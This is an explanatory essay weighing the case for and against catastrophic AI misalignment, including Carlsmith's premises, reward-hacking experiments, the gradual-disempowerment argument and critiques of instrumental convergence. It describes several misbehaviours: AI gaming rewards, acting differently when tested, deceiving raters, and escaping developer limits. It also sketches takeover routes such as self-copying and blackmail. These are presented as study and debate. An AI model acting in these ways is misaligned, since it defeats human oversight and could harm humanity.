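# Is AI misalignment a serious risk? The case for concern, the sceptics, and critiques from the Global South

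## What misalignment is and what the dispute is about

AI misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its designers or users did not intend, because of what it learned to pursue in training. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned approval during training is mildly misaligned. Some researchers think that a far more capable system with the same kind of defect could permanently take power away from humanity or kill everyone. Others find the argument for this weak, expect people to keep such systems under control, or think that talk of extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. Writers from Africa, Asia and Latin America have also asked whose dangers count in this discussion and who gets to decide.

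### From a trained model to an agent

The systems at issue are neural networks, which are programs built from many simple connected units. Their behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights, which developers set through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes errors. In post-training, they refine the result, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, a person or an automatic check gives it a score called the "reward", and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given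 time, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make an AI agent, developers add software, known as scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps towards a goal a user sets. This matters for the dispute because an agent's wrong action may take effect before anyone checks it, whereas a person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens.

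### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers by where the fault lies. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that performs at human level or better across a wide range of tasks.) In misuse, a user deliberately directs an AI system to do harm, as when a hacker gets its help in attacking critical infrastructure. In a mistake, the system causes harm because it lacks relevant information, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm against the developer's intent, as when a model gives confident answers that pass human checking even though it has the information that they are false. The paper adds structural risks, which arise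 among many people, organisations and AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing any single one of them.

Shah and colleagues use the word "knowingly" very broadly here. Behaviour qualifies if its cause lies in the system or its training, such as an ingrained bias, and the designers would not endorse that cause, even if the system hides nothing. The most extreme case is scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to comply.

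Even if the grid fails either way, the distinction matters, mainly because the remedies differ. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering work well against mistakes. For misalignment, the DeepMind researchers borrow an approach from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. Others draw the lines elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside invented facts and faulty code. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Readers who start from the "malfunctions" heading may well expect the usual fixes to be enough, which is one of the points in dispute.

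Reducing the risk of misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because a system that reliably does what its user wants will do it for a bad user too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, regard both as potentially catastrophic. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they don't think this is inevitable. Someone can therefore doubt the whole case about misalignment and still fear a catastrophe from misuse, such as the use of AI to engineer pathogens.

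Misalignment also comes in degrees. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the catastrophic argument, observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that some writers apply the word to a system's goals and others to its behaviour. On either usage, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. Hardly anyone denies that misalignment in this weak sense exists. The disagreement is over whether sufficiently capable systems will be misaligned enough to threaten people's control of their own future.

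### Two ways to end up with the wrong aim

Reward misspecification means rewarding a system in training for a measurable stand-in that differs from what people want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game on a small grid. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their tiles, and at every step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered to the agent. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that enters it has the bucket over its head and sees no dry tomatoes, so the reward reaches its maximum while the plants dry out. The researchers kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that counted the tomatoes that really were watered. Agents trained for a million steps with each of two standard learning algorithms learned to use the bucket.

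Training increased a reward *R*, while the designers cared about a different quantity, *R\**. Leike and colleagues do not blame the algorithms. They ask how the agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once, when *R* does not distinguish between them.

These were simple agents that learned the game from nothing. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the game to modern language models without further training. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini collected 13.26 points of visible reward but only 3.41 on the hidden score, while one version of Qwen3, a Chinese model, scored 5.01 on both. The prompts left out the purpose of the game, which weakens this evidence. In a companion game, a boat race, telling that Qwen model to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, where about 45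 is attainable. So a good part of the apparent cheating came from not knowing the task. Çağatan and Zhao reply that a sister model, trained to reason at length, reached 48.42 without instructions, but that may show only that the sister model is better at guessing what a game is for.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is exactly right. The system learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) placed an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that chased keys and opened whatever chests it met did very well. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half of the keys became useless, but the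 agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

The two failures differ in how much reward the agent earns. An agent with a misspecified reward earns a high reward while doing the wrong thing, whereas the key collector earned a low one because it was competently pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary failure of ability, where an agent in a new setting achieves little. They regard the competent kind as potentially more dangerous because the agent uses its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

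More varied training helps. In another of their games, the agent had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level and ignore the coin it was supposed to fetch. Moving the coin to random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error, but somebody has to guess in advance which features to vary. Thorstad reasonably questions how far these findings apply to systems trained on most of human writing, since many of the known examples depend on very simple systems and none comes near a catastrophic degree of misalignment.

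### How the dispute reached governments

The worry is older than these experiments. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with many different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, named for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including survival and resources. It is the usual reason for expecting power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later set out the argument as a chain of premises.

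In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of AI companies signed it, but Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and philanthropists with no obvious stake in the industry signed it too. The statement gives no probability and does not mention misalignment, so someone who feared only that terrorists would use AI to design germs could have signed it sincerely.

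Officials had taken up the subject by then, and an international AI Safety Summit followed the same year, but events in 2026 gave them more reason to attend to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, and its advisers included nominees of more than 30 countries and intergovernmental bodies. It judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, but that their relevant abilities were improving. It covered only evidence from before December 2025. Over the following months, AI agents broke out of the limits their developers had set, and staff of the leading laboratories issued public warnings. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gave the assessment of loss-of-control risk its own heading.

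"Governments" here covers states in very different positions. The Global South, which some writers call the Global Majority, means the countries of Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia, the Middle East and Oceania, grouped more by history and economic position than by latitude. The term is loose enough to include China, whose companies build some of the leading models; India, which has a large software industry; and Malawi, which has neither. Writers from these countries disagree with one another about AI as much as writers elsewhere do, so there is no single "Southern view".

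The grouping remains useful because the same model can do different damage in different places. Model risk comes from what an AI model can do or tends to do. Deployment risk comes from how an AI system interacts with the institutions and people around it. Current models perform worse in languages with little presence online, so they pose a greater deployment risk in a clinic that works in one of those languages, whatever their aims.

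### Existential, catastrophic, serious

The adjectives used to describe the risk obscure much of the dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord and others define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, such as an inescapable dystopia. A catastrophe can be enormous and still leave survivors who rebuild. Shah and colleagues write of "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, which also includes events from which humanity would recover. A risk can be serious with far fewer victims. For example, a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is serious for the person arrested.

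Swoboda and colleagues found that both camps shift between these senses. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who warns of disaster, seems to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on existential risk, moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without noting the shifts. Swoboda and colleagues propose reserving "existential" for extinction. That definition is clearer, but the wider sense is more useful because it includes a future in which people live under machines they can never again overrule. Such permanent disempowerment is central to the argument about misalignment.

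This confusion harms the debate. Suppose one person says AI poses a catastrophic risk, meaning a failed power grid and thousands of deaths. Another takes this to mean extinction, asks for evidence of that, and gets a list of cyberattacks. The first person thinks the list proves the claim, the second thinks it avoids the question, and both are right by their own definitions.

### Three claims in one phrase

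"Taking misalignment seriously" bundles together three claims:

1. Catastrophe from misalignment is possible.
2. It is likely enough to matter.
3. It deserves resources now, ahead of other problems or alongside them.

A person can accept the first claim without the second, or the first two without the third. Many things are possible but don't warrant attention. Someone who grants a real likelihood may still think that nothing useful can be done yet, or that the same money would save more lives elsewhere. The second claim has no fixed threshold, because how likely is "likely enough" depends on how bad the outcome would be. In the third, "ahead of" is a much stronger request than "alongside", which is the one the 2023 statement made. "Resources" can mean research grants, legislators' time, or pacing, which is deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up.

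Carlsmith's argument supports the first two claims. The objection that capable agents need not seek power applies to the second. Thorstad argues that the leading reasons for expecting catastrophe are inadequate, not that catastrophe is impossible. Those who regard AI as a normal technology that people can control also dispute the second claim, and they oppose the more drastic policies that others base on the third. The complaint about distraction, when stated carefully, applies only to the third claim, but its proponents often combine it with a separate objection that needs its own answer. In a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, for example, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the idea of AI destroying humanity very unlikely and speculative, and added that dwelling on it draws attention from what matters now.

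Most critiques from the Global South also dispute the third claim. Some are about the harms that a safety agenda leaves out, and others are about who writes the agenda and who bears the burden if development slows. But other writers from the same countries defend the claim on behalf of people who would have to live with a loss of control they did nothing to cause.

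## The case that misaligned AI could be catastrophic

Joe Carlsmith wrote the most carefully argued version of the case while he was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, so that readers could dispute each one separately. His estimates cover the period up to 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

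Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that seek power, because he thinks people would probably notice and contain the harm from those that don't. An AI agent with the wrong aims and enough skill would work against the people trying to stop it, unlike a crashed plane, which stays where it fell, or the contamination from a nuclear meltdown, which spreads, but not on purpose.

### Six premises

Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand the world well enough to predict how gaining or keeping power would affect those objectives. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".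 A system doesn't have to be superintelligent to qualify, since a few dangerous skills could be enough. He gave the premise a 65% probability, drawing on his colleagues' forecasts and expert opinion, and thought it would be oddly confident to go below 10%.

Even if people can build such systems, they may not want to. Some tasks, such as translating a document or classifying a protein, don't seem to need an agent with plans. Carlsmith still put 80% on strong incentives to build APS systems, mainly because planning is so useful for running a company, a laboratory or a campaign. He also counts indirect incentives. If people want tables and the cheapest ones are made of flammable wood, they have an incentive to make flammable tables, although nobody wants the flammability. Similarly, training on huge amounts of internet text may be the cheapest way to get a useful system, and it also teaches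 the system a good deal about its own situation. Carlsmith left the other 20% for a world in which people use collections of specialised tools instead.

Carlsmith's premise about alignment difficulty is that it will be much harder to build an APS system that never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters than to build one that would seek power in such ways but still looks attractive enough to release. Part of his reason is instrumental convergence, which would give a capable planner with a bad objective some reason to seek power. He doesn't claim that aligned systems are impossible, or that every system will seek power.

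The other part of Carlsmith's reason is that developers have poor control over AI systems' objectives. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), he imagines a system that learns to earn ten out of ten from a human rater. Good work is a reasonable way for a weak system to earn that score. A much stronger one might deceive the rater, change the rater's preferences or, in the extreme case, seize the rater's arm and force it onto the button. This example shows reward misspecification in a more capable agent. His example of goal misgeneralisation is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception.

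Developers can also build systems whose goals extend only five minutes ahead, limit their skills, or restrict what they can reach. All of these make a system less useful. One with a five-minute horizon, for example, is safer but worse at running a factory. Carlsmith nevertheless thought that such tools might be good enough, and that training hard against visible power-seeking might remove most of it. He gave the premise a 40% chance of being true.

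Next, somebody has to release such a system, and it has to do great damage. Carlsmith sets the threshold at more than a trillion dollars, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and puts the probability of this step at 65%. To explain why people would release a dangerous system, he imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees far cleverer than humans. The chimpanzees would design vaccines and help people win elections in exchange for food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a good chance. Someone would use them during a pandemic, and those who refused to use them would lose elections and fall behind their rivals. The main counterarguments are that earlier, smaller failures would put people on their guard, and that developers lose a great deal from large failures. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost the company about $20 billion directly.

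Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would go much further and disempower humanity. A system could steal money, copy itself onto other people's computers, pay or blackmail humans to work for it, or take over automated factories and weapons. AI systems could disempower humanity without any one of them being in charge, just as humans have power over chimpanzees without a single human ruling them. Carlsmith also lists obstacles, such as the billions of dollars it costs to build a chip factory, the time laboratory experiments take, and the AI systems that defenders would have.

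Finally, Carlsmith put 95% on permanent disempowerment being an existential catastrophe, though he admitted that he hadn't thought about this premise very much. AI systems might conceivably build a good world without us. Carlsmith allows that sharing power with them could be right, but he wants humanity to choose that knowingly, which it would not have done in this scenario.

### What the numbers give

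Each credence is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The 40% for disempowerment, for instance, is the chance of it if power-seeking AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the credences in the column gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% |
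| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded this to about 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new credences for the separate premises, but changing one or two of them is enough to reach about 10%. With the other premises unchanged, doubling alignment difficulty to 80% gives 10.3%. Setting feasibility and incentives to 100% gives 9.9%, without any more pessimism about alignment. Someone who expects people to contain nearly all such failures, and so cuts disempowerment from 40% to 10%, gets 1.3%.

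Halving the probability of any premise halves the total, but some premises could raise the total more than others. Setting the last premise to 100% would add only about a quarter of a percentage point. Setting both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to 100% would bring the total to 32%, so those two premises are the most worth arguing about.

Carlsmith had limited confidence in his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also pointed out that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The 5% is a rough judgement rather than a measurement, and it is useful mainly because readers who disagree with it can identify which premises they dispute.

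### Do long chains of premises mislead?

Some critics say that this method makes estimates too low, a problem they call the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any uncertain claim more than about 90%, so the total falls as the list of claims grows. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if they only split the same story into smaller steps. People also struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would know that their safeguards had failed repeatedly, and they ought to be more pessimistic about the next safeguard than they feel today. A catastrophe might also bypass a premise altogether. For example, a system could escape from a laboratory even if nobody had found it attractive to release.

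Readers argued about this when Carlsmith posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One thought it was very confident to be about 95% sure that no such disaster would happen by 2070, and suspected a mistake in the method. Another replied that good forecasters of world events often break questions into steps, because people tend to overrate the chance of dramatic events. For example, a clash between two armies feels like the start of a war, but war seems less likely once you ask how often such clashes lead to one.

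Carlsmith accepts that all of these biases are possible, but he argues that estimating the conclusion directly, or from very few premises, can hide how many separate things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%, close to the original result. He admits that this isn't much of a test, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

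His answer to the point about bypassed premises is weaker. He concedes that his figure is a lower bound, and adds his percentage point or two. But in the forum discussion he said only that he didn't see the most obvious bypassing scenarios as more than about half of the risk. Half would be a lot, since the true total would then be twice the product of the premises.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks what must happen for there to be a catastrophe. Lifland would instead ask what must happen for the world to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He relates this to a point by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that it may be more natural to see many routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. Suppose that safety needs four achievements and that each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it. None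 of these estimates sounds extreme, but the chance of getting all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of failure.

The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but anyone who finds both sets of inputs plausible has inconsistent intuitions and would do better to look for the conflict than to average the answers. The objection is a good reason not to treat 5% as an upper limit, but it doesn't support a high figure by itself, because a list of necessary achievements is as easy to pad as a list of premises.

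### Why trial and error may not be enough

Aircraft became safe because engineers studied crashes and fixed the causes. Carlsmith thinks much of AI will become safer in the same way, since obviously dangerous products, such as house-cleaning robots that kill pets, will not sell well. He is more worried about systems that work well and seem well behaved.

Tests are less informative when the system being tested can respond to them. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with simulated organisms that copied themselves. To limit how fast they copied, Ofria's program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. He then varied the environment's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to copy faster only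 some of the time, so some escaped deletion. Selection alone produced this behaviour, without any plans or understanding on the organisms' part. A system that did understand what its examiners wanted, and that would gain influence once released, would have a reason to behave well until then.

A developer with doubts about a system may release it anyway, because extra months of testing cost money and let rivals catch up. As more developers become able to build APS systems, the chance also grows that at least one of them is overconfident or reckless. Carlsmith doesn't treat a race to the bottom as inevitable. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, but regulation and legal liability may keep them from cutting safety too far. Competition is therefore worrying partly because similar rules for AI may not exist in time, or in every country that matters.

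Carlsmith also expects "warning shots", meaning failures in weaker systems that people catch and correct. The AI agents that broke out of their developers' limits in 2026 fit that description. Warning shots should help, but he gives reasons not to rely on them. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they detect. More capable systems will also make fewer visible mistakes, whether or not their aims have improved, so a year with few failures could mean either that developers have fixed the problem or that the systems now hide it better. People can also understand a danger without acting on it, as with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

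That comparison can be overdone. Carlsmith notes that high-profile accidents helped push countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps too far, and that people have largely held back from human cloning. A frightening enough AI failure might lead to bans that now look politically impossible.

Proponents are unwilling to count on this because nobody could learn from an error that let AI systems take control for good. Carlsmith compares a capable power-seeking system to an engineered virus that could kill nearly everyone. A laboratory can't learn to store such a virus safely by letting it out a few times. Similarly, the methods for keeping AI systems in check would have to work the first time they were used on systems able to take control, although people could only have practised on systems that weren't.

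A lot then depends on how similar the weaker and stronger systems are. If abilities grow gradually and the same faults keep turning up, experience with one generation should help with the next. It would help less if abilities jumped, or if stronger systems learned to conceal faults that weaker ones showed openly. The argument supports a much higher standard of safety than we demand of bridges, but it doesn't show that developers will fail to meet that standard.

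### Yudkowsky and Soares: catastrophe by default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, think developers will almost certainly fail to align a superintelligence. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would kill everyone. They think this would be the normal result of those methods, and that avoiding it would take something extraordinary.

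Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow modern AI systems more than they design them, and nobody can tell what a system's goals are by looking at its weights. They expect those goals to be related to its training only in some strange and unpredictable way, much as the taste for sugar that once led people to energy-rich food now leads them to sweeteners with no calories. They argue that very few of the goals that might result would be best served by keeping humans alive and free. The system could be a threat without hating anyone, because it would have uses for the energy and materials that people depend on, and a reason to stop them from building a rival.

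Yudkowsky and Soares's argument rests on stronger assumptions than Carlsmith's. It requires a superintelligence that could defeat all of humanity, whereas Carlsmith's requires only systems that beat people at a few powerful tasks, and allows for many separate failures that add up over years. If we grant feasibility and incentives, Carlsmith's other four credences multiply to 9.9%, while Yudkowsky and Soares's would have to multiply to nearly 100%. That would require current training to produce bad aims almost every time, and every combination of monitoring, narrow skills and restricted access to be insufficient.

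They do not need some of Carlsmith's premises. They set no deadline, and their claim is conditional, so someone who thinks superintelligence is centuries away, or that the methods will change first, could accept it without worrying.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that because developers can't specify a system's aims precisely, those aims will leave no room for people. Imprecise training has so far produced chatbots that are often flawed but usually helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that good behaviour in a system too weak to take over is little evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. They may be right, but then almost nothing observed before such a system exists could count as evidence of safety, which makes near-certainty in either direction hard to justify.

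### Losing influence without any plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to the same end in which no AI system plots against anyone. People deliberately influence economies, states and cultures by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think these systems serve people as well as they do mostly because institutions need human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A company needs staff and customers, and a state needs taxpayers. If machines did nearly everything better and more cheaply, these institutions would lose much of their reason to look after people.

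The change would come through ordinary decisions. Firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers would outcompete firms that insisted on human approval. People would stop training for work they expected machines to take over, which would speed up the replacement. As wages shrank, people would lose power as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Voters might try to use the state to protect themselves, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from AI to spend part of their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. Pressure in one area would make it harder for people to resist in the others.

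In the milder outcome, people remain rich, perhaps through public payments or shares in companies, and growth figures look excellent, but the economy increasingly serves purposes that aren't theirs. In the worse outcome, AI systems outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

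This argument doesn't depend on Carlsmith's premises about alignment difficulty and power-seeking, and it would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues also apply "alignment" to societies, meaning how far an economy or a state gives people what they want, and they argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions isn't enough. Strictly, their argument is about loss of control more than about AI misalignment.

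But it has its own requirements. AI must replace people in almost every role that gives them influence, including those where many would prefer to deal with a human. Redistribution must fail, or at least not preserve people's say in decisions, and voters must not secure their position while they still can. Carlsmith's catastrophe, by contrast, could begin in a few laboratories while most people still had jobs.

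*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies another requirement, uninterrupted progress in AI. If the economy were in enough trouble that most people lost their income, spending on new chips and power stations might also stop, and the replacement of humans would stall.

Another objection is that the scenario unfolds slowly, so people would have years to notice what was happening and pass laws against it. Societies have recovered from very bad concentrations of power before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that in all the historical cases the systems still relied on humans, who therefore kept some influence over them. If that dependence goes away, past recoveries would not prove that societies could recover again. Their account of the incentives is more convincing than their claim that the result would be permanent, which depends on several institutions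 failing together and never recovering.

### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

Unlike these writers' work, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a summary of the scientific evidence. The governments that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned the series it belongs to and left the content to experts. The report judges that current systems fall short of what a loss of control requires but are getting closer, which bears mostly on the early parts of Carlsmith's argument. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a German news summary, the experts regard autonomous systems as particularly risky because humans find it harder to step in and limit the damage.

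*2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP, warns that AI systems can change their behaviour to suit their context, which makes safety tests harder to interpret. This behaviour is a mild form of what Carlsmith was worried about in 2021. It doesn't show that the systems seek power, since a model may only have learned what test questions tend to look like. But it does mean that developers can take less reassurance from a good test result.

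## The objection that capable agents need not seek power

Instrumental convergence turns a flawed aim into a threat to humanity. Without it, a system that cared slightly too much about green tea would only make poor decisions about tea. Carlsmith relies on it in arguing for both the difficulty of alignment and high-impact power-seeking. But several philosophers who have examined the idea closely think it supports much less than its defenders have claimed.

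### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A brilliant machine might want only to make paperclips. The instrumental convergence thesis adds that some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources, which later writers often group together as power. A machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. The argument is attractive because it seems to work even if we know nothing about what the machine wants.

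Thorstad thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates two claims, that power would help with many goals and that agents would therefore pursue it. The case for catastrophe depends on an even stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad accepts that power is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the rest for one of them, so we can't tell whether it will pursue something useful until we know what else it values. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and would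 probably fail anyway.

Some people reply that a superintelligence would acquire power so easily that these drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks would be small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This answer works well for moral drawbacks but is weaker for the risk of failure, which does shrink as an agent becomes more capable.

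Even an agent that does pursue power may not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want some money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. Thorstad points out that most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give the example of nation-states, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

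Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to be dangerous. An agent might give far too little weight to some forms of human disempowerment, or it might value something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. A system that overvalues green tea is dangerous in the second way only if it would sacrifice human freedom for an amount of tea it could obtain.

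Whether power is useful depends on what "power" means. If it means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but Gallow notes that birthday candles are useful in the same sense if you give up nothing to have them. If it means having more options, it isn't always useful, because more options take longer to choose from and may make others resentful. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments for instrumental convergence also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

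### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove the thesis. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt, represents the world as a finite set of states. Each state has a reward, and in each the agent can take certain actions, which lead to other states. The discount rate, γ, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for little, and when it is near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

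Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the best future reward the agent could get from there, averaged over the different sets of rewards it might have:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

*V\** is the best total reward available from state *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E means the average over possible rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

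In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down for good or carry on. If it carries on, it can choose among three other end states, and it stays in whichever one it enters. Each of the four end states has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The power of shutdown is the average of a single draw, 1/2, while the power of carrying on is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will shut down if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards, which happens one time in four.

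The theorem doesn't need random rewards. Suppose the four rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them to the end states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, and the other 18 favour carrying on. Turner and colleagues call each reassignment a permutation, and their claims about what "most" rewards favour are based on counting permutations. They prove that, under certain conditions, at least as many permutations favour the action with more options as favour the other. One condition is that the larger set of options contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set.

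The tendency gets stronger as the number of options grows. With 99 end states besides shutdown, shutdown would be best only one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state. Avoiding the ghost keeps thousands of possible futures open, so most ways of assigning rewards favour staying alive, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's usual score.

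The agent's time horizon also matters. If the agent in the example cared only about the next step, it would compare the reward for shutdown with the reward for the first state it would enter by carrying on. If both rewards are random, it would shut down half the time. This gives some support for building systems with short horizons.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved this only for optimal policies in finite worlds, and that trained systems are rarely optimal on complex tasks, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Even in simple worlds, the option that leads to more power isn't always better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the second action is best for two thirds of random rewards. This can happen because power measures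 how much reward a state offers on average, not how often it offers the most.

### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, whereas the case for catastrophe is about disempowering people. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an agent would try to take over.

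Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents. Thorstad objects that getting rid of people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is also only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

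His second challenge replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If nine dream states replace the one shutdown state in the earlier example, there are 12 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland nine times out of 12. The agent that usually avoided shutdown now usually chooses Dreamland.

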